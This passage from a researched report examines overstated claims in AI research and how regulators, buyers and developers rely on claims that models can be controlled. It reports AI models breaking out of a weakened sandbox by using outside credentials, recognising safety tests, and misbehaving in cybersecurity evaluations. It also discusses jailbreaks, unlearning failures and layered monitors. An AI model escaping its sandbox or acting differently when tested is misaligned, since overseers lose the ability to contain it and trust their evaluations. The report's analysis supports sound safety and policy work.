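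The scores change with a claim's wording. In one experiment, the team rewrote a claim from a real paper at several strengths and kept the evidence the same. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof, while one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Claims with high scores also used more words such as "fully", "completely" and "exactly", which are similar to the phrase "precise control" in steering papers.

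To check the scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Their agreement with the models was 0.62, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. That is respectable for a judgement task, but 30 claims are only about 0.3% of the total. The team also picked them from across the full range of scores, and extreme cases are easier to agree on than ordinary ones.

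Giving the models the peer reviews made their scoring slightly harsher, raising the average score by 0.028. Most scores below 0.3 went up and most above 0.7 went down. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but noise would produce the same pattern, because extreme scores are partly due to chance and tend to be less extreme when the scoring is repeated.

None of this gives a rate of overstatement. James and colleagues plot the distribution of scores but set no score above which a claim counts as overstated. They aimed to train an automatic detector, and they recommend that a person look more closely at claims with high scores.

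The sample would also make a rate hard to interpret. James and colleagues wanted reliable reviews, and reviewers often disagree, so they used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. But bold claims with thin evidence may be especially likely to divide reviewers, and if so, the sample leaves out many of the worst papers. The score also compares a claim only with the evidence in the same paper, so a result that later fails to replicate can still score 0.

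### Leads on leaderboards

The strong claim that a method is "state of the art" is easy to search for. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) counted the accepted papers whose abstracts contain the phrase, as Turner and colleagues' abstract on steering does. In 2025, the share ranged from 20% at ACL, a language processing conference (down from 33% in 2021), to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference (down from 53%). These counts include abstracts that use the phrase only to describe rival methods, and they miss abstracts that use "the best performance" instead.

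To see how much support such claims usually have, Oh took ten public leaderboards that rank models by their average score over many tasks. They cover language models, speech recognition, models that handle images and text, video generation, tables of data and forecasting. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models (14 on the two forecasting leaderboards) and gave the higher-ranked model of each pair three tests:

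- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead from task to task.
- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order would mean removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Suppose one model beats another by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others. Its average lead is 1.2 points, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the five differences, so it passes the test of size. But it wins on only 20% of the tasks, and removing the one it won would put it behind.

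The share of pairs in which the leader failed at least one test ranged from 39% on an MMLU leaderboard to 75% on one of the forecasting leaderboards. Across all 1,702 pairs, the share was 52%, which supports the "more than half" in Oh's abstract. But it was below half on four of the ten leaderboards, including both for general language models. Oh also writes that the rates stay above 50% even with the most lenient threshold for any one test, but a table in the paper shows them between 35% and 75% when the required win rate drops to 50%.

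These are percentages of pairs of models, not of papers. Many of the pairs are models in, say, eleventh and twelfth place, about which nobody had claimed anything. On the MMLU leaderboard, failures were more common among the top ten models (53%) than among the top twenty (39%), so claims to first place probably have weaker support than the overall figure suggests. A failed test means that the leader is better described as "ranks first on average" than as "state of the art", not that it is worse than its rival. Papers that average a steering method's results over hundreds of concepts could use the same tests.

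### Claims that a language model withdrew

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, noticed that recent GPT models weaken or withdraw a paper's claims when asked to make the paper hold up under review. One possible reason was that the original claims were overstated.

In one study, 12 models revised 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that had appeared before ChatGPT, so no chatbot had helped write them. GPT-6 Astra withdrew 7.9% of the claims in the paragraphs and softened another 38%. No other model withdrew more than 1%. When the prompt asked the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns, the number of claims GPT-6 Astra withdrew rose to 46.

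Two PhD students then read the full papers and judged these 46 claims, mixed with 12 that the model had kept or softened. They agreed that 28 of the model's changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Both students considered 20 of the changed claims to be overstated or contradicted by the paper's own results, and only four to be supported.

This is good evidence that human authors overstate results, but it can't show how often, since most of the claims were sampled because a model had objected to them. Still, at least 4% of the 482 claims in the 77 paragraphs were overstated or wrong, and nobody has checked most of the others against the full papers.

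The models also overcorrected. The students examined 60 qualifications that three models had added without support in the paragraph, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. In one redundant qualification, GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more.

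Another of the team's checks suggests that automatic counts of overstatement may be unreliable. They had an LLM judge label all 482 claims using only a sheet of each paper's methods and results. Two other students labelled 40 of the claims. The students agreed with 9 of the judge's 12 "supported" labels and none of its 12 "overstated" ones. James and colleagues gave their models the reviews and passages from the papers themselves, so those models may have done better. But their check on 30 claims doesn't show whether the high scores in particular were right. The same doubt applies to *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), which includes a prompt asking a model to rate overclaiming in an abstract from 1 to 10.

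Older models made the opposite mistake when they summarised papers. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (2025) describes research in which AI summaries were much more likely to overgeneralise than the original authors' text, particularly when the researchers told the model not to exaggerate. The two results don't conflict, because summarising and revising are different tasks, but together they make it risky to assume that a model's wording is neutral.

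### Whether exaggeration starts in the release or the paper

Researchers have counted exaggerations in press releases, but only for health research. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's when the data showed only a correlation, and conclusions about people that the paper had not drawn from its work on animals or cells. If a paper reports that wine drinkers have more cancer and the release says that wine raises the risk, the release counts as exaggerated.

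*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015. The last two columns of the table show how often news stories exaggerated when the release did and when it did not.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News, 2011 | News, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
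| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% and 17% | 49% and 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% and 18% | 82% and 16% |
| Animals or cells to people | 36% | 21% | 86% and 10% | 72% and 9% |

The link between release and news held up for causal claims and animal research but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault, since it could include a press officer's sensible warning against eating too much chocolate if the paper gave no such warning. The fall in claims about people may have come from an agreement by British universities to be open about animal research. According to Bratton and colleagues, an earlier follow-up, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues' *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), found a broadly similar pattern in releases from journals.

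These studies count only the exaggeration that a release added to its paper. They miss releases that repeat a paper's own exaggeration, which seems to be the more common problem. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 clinical trials and their press releases for spin, such as playing up a side result when the main one was not statistically significant. The conclusions of 28 abstracts had spin. Of the releases about those 28 papers, 93% also had spin, compared with 17% of the rest. So 26 of the 33 releases with spin were about papers whose abstracts already had it.

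*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that about 40% of 168 papers with only correlational data claimed a cause. When the paper did not, 28% of press releases in early 2014 and 13% in early 2015 added a causal claim. The drop came just after Sumner and colleagues published their study of health news, but Bratton and colleagues point out that this evidence is also only correlational. The rate in 2011 was about 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

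A press office can exaggerate a careful paper. MIT's did when it wrote that a steering method works on "any general concept". In health research, though, press offices more often repeat what the scientists wrote. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI, and the health figures may not apply there, because AI companies often announce their own results, with no separate press office or journal between the researchers and the public.

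The closest study in computing, *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), drew on interviews with researchers in human-computer interaction. The researchers could usually proofread a release, but errors still got through. One release wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder, and the story stayed in the international news for days after the university retracted it. The interviews show how such errors happen but do not measure how often they occur.

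Research on AI news is also only indirectly relevant, as neither work cited here compares a press release with the paper it describes. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US newspapers were generally cautious about AI, but more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Nielsen is more critical of the coverage in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writing that reporters tend to follow industry sources and often accept their claims at face value.

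### Competition, reviewing and short abstracts

Oh blames competition for overstatement in machine learning abstracts. Authors who hedge their conclusions are at a disadvantage against those who don't, Oh argues, so nobody wants to be the first to hedge. This is plausible, but Oh does not test it, and the evidence elsewhere is mixed. James and colleagues cite 2025 research by Stavrova and others, which found that papers with promotional abstracts received more citations and public attention. The promotional wording may have attracted that attention, or researchers with more exciting results may be more likely to use such wording.

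*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found no link between a topic's acceptance rate and how promotional its papers' titles or abstracts were. But the test compared averages for whole topics, so a boastful paper could still have an advantage over a modest one on the same topic. The list of promotional words also includes "promising" and "potential", which authors often use to express caution.

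Press officers may gain little from exaggerating. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The replication found almost no difference for such claims. But in a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

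People disagree about whether peer review reduces overstatement. Bowman (2021) writes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that it already polices overclaiming "to a significant extent". Oh complains that conferences do not penalise claims that go beyond the evidence, and that reviewers encourage such claims by demanding comparisons with the latest state of the art. The health studies partly support Oh's view, since the papers that inferred causation from correlation had all passed peer review, but the studies can't show how many more such claims reviewers had removed.

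If AI reviewers become common, authors may have a reason to add caveats that don't help readers. Liao and colleagues had two language models review revised paragraphs, then review them again after another model had deleted only the unsupported qualifications. The overall score fell by 0.82 on a ten-point scale, although the shorter versions may also have lost some content. But most of the qualifications the students checked were redundant, and four human readers found the heavily qualified versions harder to read than versions that had only been polished.

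Of the possible explanations, the shortness of abstracts has the least direct evidence. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* notes that many readers see only the abstract and that authors are under pressure to make it eye-catching, but this concerns attention more than length. A word limit does make it tempting to leave out the name of the one model tested. Eldan and Russinovich's paper on forgetting Harry Potter fits this explanation, since it makes a sweeping claim in the abstract and gives the caveats in the body. But Siddique and colleagues reported all three of their results on bias in their abstract, including the 1% gain, so a short abstract doesn't force anyone to exaggerate. A proper test would compare the same claim in the abstract and in the body of many papers. James and colleagues scored abstracts and introductions together,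 so their scores can't be used for this comparison.

### The opposite mistake

Their scale also runs only from well stated to overstated, so it has no rating for claims that are too weak. Bowman calls making such claims "underclaiming", and he had in mind researchers who react against hype by describing language models as less capable than they are.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 and 69, but other researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also looked at ten 2021 conference papers that analysed the weaknesses of language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only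 BERT, from 2018.

He also objects to test sets built from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero whatever its ability, and similar models will do badly too. Such a set can help researchers find weaknesses, but a model's raw score on it doesn't measure its ability.

These examples are well chosen, but like the seven cases of claimed control, they don't show how often the problem occurs. Bowman gives mainly practical reasons for taking them seriously. A company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who insist that it can't work, and may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that it is biased. Understating what models can do also leaves people less prepared for more capable ones. He is clear that hype is harmful too.

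Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it. This rule also applies to researchers who re-test claims of control. Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that steering moved a third of answers the wrong way, but they tested Llama 2 7B, which was released in 2023. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks worked on steered models, but the prompts were designed as attacks. Both findings are useful, but citing them to claim that steering doesn't work would overstate a negative result.

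## How law and safety decisions rely on claims of control

Some laws and safety decisions rely on developers being able to control what a model knows or does. A European regulator may order a company to erase someone's data, and a US agency may require the models it buys to be politically neutral. The documents behind such decisions differ widely in how much proof they require.

### Personal data inside a model

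The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company delete their personal data. Deletion is fairly simple in a database, where each person has a record. A language model has no such record, because training spreads information about a person across weights that also serve other purposes. How the right applies to models is still in dispute (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

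In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national data protection authorities, explained when a model counts as anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators can't assume that a trained model contains no personal data. They must be satisfied that the chance of obtaining data about anyone in the training set is insignificant, whether someone tries by inspecting the model's internals or by asking it questions. They must also consider every means a person would be reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use.

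A company that unlawfully trained a model on personal data has a lot to gain from a finding that it then made the model anonymous, because the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation. Regulators could still act against the original training. The Board therefore warns that "a mere assertion of anonymity of the model is not enough". It wants regulators to look at who tested the model, how, how extensively and with what results. A company that can't back up its claim may have broken the GDPR's rule on accountability.

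The Board also writes that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Research on unlearning supports this caution, because models that seemed to have forgotten information often still produced it when researchers asked in another way.

The opinion mentions unlearning as an extra safeguard. A company could, for example, let people report that a model repeats their data and then try unlearning techniques. It could also use "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data", a description that does not guarantee success. Such steps can count in the company's favour when a regulator weighs its interests against people's rights, but the Board distinguishes them from measures the law already requires. For unlawful training, the Board lists stronger remedies, including an order to erase part of the dataset or, if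 that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

The Board returned to the subject in July 2026 with a draft for public consultation, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). According to Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), the draft acknowledges that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something today, but its requirements don't always take this into account, possibly including those on sensitive data, such as health information that a company collects by accident. Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* lists the safeguards, including resistance to extraction and continuous monitoring of outputs, and mentions unlearning alongside them.

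### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect two different things from unlearning. One is removal, after which particular training data no longer affects the model. The surest method is to train a new model without that data, which is often far too expensive. The other is suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely through further training, editing the model or filtering its answers. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress outputs.

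Even perfect removal would not guarantee that a model stops producing similar material. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, if a company retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of similar patients, the model may correctly infer that patient's illness when a user supplies their age and address.

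Suppression can conflict with removal. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out someone's phone number has to recognise the number, so the company may need to keep the information the person wants deleted.

These arguments would hold no matter how good the algorithms became, and they justify the abstract's conclusion that unlearning is "not a general-purpose solution" for limiting what models do. The paper is less convincing when it predicts that technical solutions are unlikely to improve much soon, because it does not compare unlearning methods over time and Lizzo and Heck's 2026 results suggest some progress.

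Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts to remove the data and suppress related outputs, rather than give up on imperfect methods or demand perfect results. A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Google's search results provides a precedent. The court required Google to remove links from the European versions of its search engine, with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from finding them. Google did not have to delete the underlying information or remove the links worldwide.

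### Neutral models for the US government

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the second principle, "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts for such judgments or can readily find out about them.

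The neutrality principle makes two demands that need different evidence. An agency can test whether a model's answers are neutral by asking it questions. But the answers can't show whether the developer intended a slant, because a model can also pick one up from its training text. The agency would need to know what the developer did in training to determine intent.

The order allows for some of these difficulties. As published in the Federal Register, it directs the government's budget office to "account for technical limitations in complying with this order" when writing the detailed guidance. It also lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model.

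The guidance came in December 2025 from the budget office's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often includes benchmark scores
- tutorials or other guides for users
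- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

None of these has to include a test of political bias. Vought puts the results of such tests in a second tier, which agencies may request if they need more assurance. His memo's example is a test with paired prompts on political topics. An agency might ask a model for one speech in favour of a tax cut and one against it, then compare their length, quality and warnings.

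The budget office's memo lets each agency decide whether to ask vendors to measure and disclose their models' political bias, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated it by reporting that the office was directing vendors to do so. But Vought also requires agencies to obtain enough information to determine whether a model complies with the principles. A usage policy and an inbox can hardly show that a model is neutral, so an agency that takes this duty seriously will often need the optional tests. Many agencies buy through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model.

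The penalty is based on the assumption that vendors can correct the violations they find. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, but the memo is less clear about a vendor that tries and fails. A correction can introduce another slant, as Anthropic found when adjusting a feature for opposition to abortion changed Claude's answers on immigration. An agency would therefore need to repeat the whole bias test after a correction, not just the question that led to the complaint.

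An essay in Lawfare argues that the government needs to know where a developer's data came from, how it trained and evaluated the model, and what safeguards it uses. The essay's author belongs to a coalition that has complained that federal use of Grok, xAI's model, breaches a White House order requiring neutral AI. The four minimum documents could not settle that complaint. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

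### Evidence that safeguards work

Bias in a purchased model usually shows up in ordinary use, but a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may go untested until it is needed. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter on the general-purpose models that pose the largest risks. Companies that sign it accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognise the importance, once safeguards are in place, of "continuously assessing their effectiveness".

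Most papers on control provide less than the word "continuously" requires. Cheng and colleagues found that edits to a model can fade when developers train it further, so the result of a test before release may not hold for a later version. "State of the art" is a weaker assurance, because the best available method may still be poor.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company has to submit a report before it releases a model and update the report as risks change. The report covers the safeguards, the model's behaviour and any evaluations by outsiders. Signing and following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, so regulators can still ask whether a safeguard works.

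Governments also rely on summaries of the research. The interim International AI Safety Report, from May 2024, stated that "'Machine unlearning' can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as help with making bioweapons. Bogen and colleagues object that dangerous knowledge has no clear boundary. Someone can work out the formulas of toxic molecules from school chemistry, and few people would want a model that knew no chemistry. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. The interim report claimed only that unlearning "can help", so these objections do not refute it, but they are good reasons not to rely on unlearning alone.

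The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), has contributions from over 100 experts. It is meant to give decision-makers evidence without recommending particular policies, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. A briefing by Fattahi (2026), also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists among the report's main findings that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. This affects every decision that depends on a test of behaviour, including developers' risk ratings of their own models.

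### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes one of the tests behind the rating. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

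Anthropic kept its overall risk rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, even though the model broke out of the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its assessment of a model called Mythos Preview. It raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, citing cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the change reflected its "increased uncertainty" after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

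That caution seems right, because Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% is also not an estimate of misconduct in real use, because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, which probably raised the rate.

The ratings rest on more than tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, starts its case on sabotage with prior expectations, such as those based on experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates, and then assesses the current models. These arguments support each other less than they seem to, because experience with earlier models comes partly from similar tests. If awareness distorted those tests as well, both arguments would be weaker.

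Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its Mythos Preview assessment, for security or commercial reasons, and gave the removed text to an internal review team. The reports also have cut-off dates, and the August report covers events only up to 15 July, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A government or customer also cannot tell from the word "low" alone how likely a serious failure is.

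### A supplier's control as a security risk

The US government's case against Anthropic rests on the worry that a developer has too much control over its model, whereas the earlier cases concerned too little. Anthropic had declined to remove two restrictions on the government's use of Claude, one on lethal autonomous warfare and the other on surveillance of Americans, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. It argued that the military and its contractors could not depend on a company that might "pull the plug at any time" because of its views, as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

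On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

An "ability to influence" a model can mean several things. A company can cut off access by closing an account, which requires no control over the model's behaviour. It can make a model refuse certain military requests through training or a system prompt, as developers routinely do, if imperfectly. Making a model secretly fail at chosen military tasks while working normally otherwise would require finer control than the experiments on steering and editing have shown.

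The argument about pulling the plug requires only that the supplier can cut off access. A supplier could also disrupt a military system by changing the model's behaviour, and a clumsy change with unexpected side effects could do more damage than a precise one. The ruling is therefore not evidence that Anthropic can control Claude precisely, and the failures of steering vectors do not count against the ruling.

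Any company that hosts or updates a model has this power, not only Anthropic. Suppliers differ in how they might use it and in whether the buyer has an alternative. Anthropic argued that the government could simply have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The appeals ruling does not settle the whole dispute, because the Pentagon made a second designation under a different law, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its appeal brief. In August, a federal court in California found that the second designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

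### The cost of each mistake

A decision-maker can rely on a control that fails or reject one that would have helped. Suppose the control works with probability p. If it works, relying on it brings a benefit B, and if it fails, relying on it causes a loss L. Compared with doing without the control, relying on it is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + B)

The control has to work more than half the time if the loss equals the benefit, and more than 90% of the time if the loss is nine times the benefit.

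The same evidence can be enough for one decision and not for another, partly because some failures are harder to correct. If a chatbot gives out a person's old address after a company has tried to suppress it, the person can complain again and the company can add a filter. If a company publishes a model's weights because it believes it has removed dangerous knowledge, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which knowledge of biological hazards came back after unlearning, when the model was trained further on unrelated, harmless material.

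Rejecting imperfect controls also has drawbacks. If a regulator refused to accept any unlearning method, a company that received a deletion request might have to retrain its model or delete it. Bogen and colleagues think it would be an extreme reading of the law to require deleting a whole model over one person's request. Deletion would also deprive everyone else of the model. In the Pentagon's case, the government was trying to work out how to use Anthropic's Mythos against cyber threats while defending its designation of the company in court.

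Often the best choice is to use a control without accepting everything its developer claims for it. Suppose a model reveals someone's address in 50 of 1,000 test prompts, and suppression reduces this to 2. The person is much better off, so a regulator should want the company to use suppression. But the two remaining answers show that the model can still reveal the address, so the company should not be allowed to describe the address as erased.

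Combining controls can help if they fail in different cases. Suppose safety training fails to stop 5% of harmful requests and a separate monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But if the monitor misses every request that gets past the training, 5% still get past both, and the monitor adds no protection. A developer who relies on several safeguards should therefore test them together.

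### Evidence to ask for

The table lists what a decision-maker could request in each case. Some of these requests already appear in the documents above, such as the EDPB's questions about who tested a model and how.

| Decision | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Accept that a company has met a deletion request | A list of the data removed and whether the company retrained the model. For suppression, how often the information still appears with new wording, other languages and deliberate attacks |
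| Treat a model as anonymous | Attempts to extract data about many different people, both through questions and from the weights, by testers with at least as much access as a likely attacker |
| Buy a politically neutral model | Paired political questions that the vendor has not seen, put to the product as the agency will use it and repeated after every correction or update |
| Accept a safeguard under the EU code | The success rate of attacks with and without the safeguard. If the weights are public, the same test after further training |
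| Rely on a developer's risk rating | Rates of misbehaviour when researchers raise and lower the model's suspicion of a test, and a review by outsiders who can read the redacted text |
| Depend on one supplier | Who can change the model or switch it off, whether the buyer can keep a fixed version, and how long a move to another supplier would take |

The number of tests should depend on how many people will use the model and how much harm a failure would do. If 3,000 varied attempts to extract personal data all fail, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a million similar requests could still disclose personal data 1,000 times. To rule out more than ten disclosures with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 attempts, all of them failures, that resemble those of real users and attackers.
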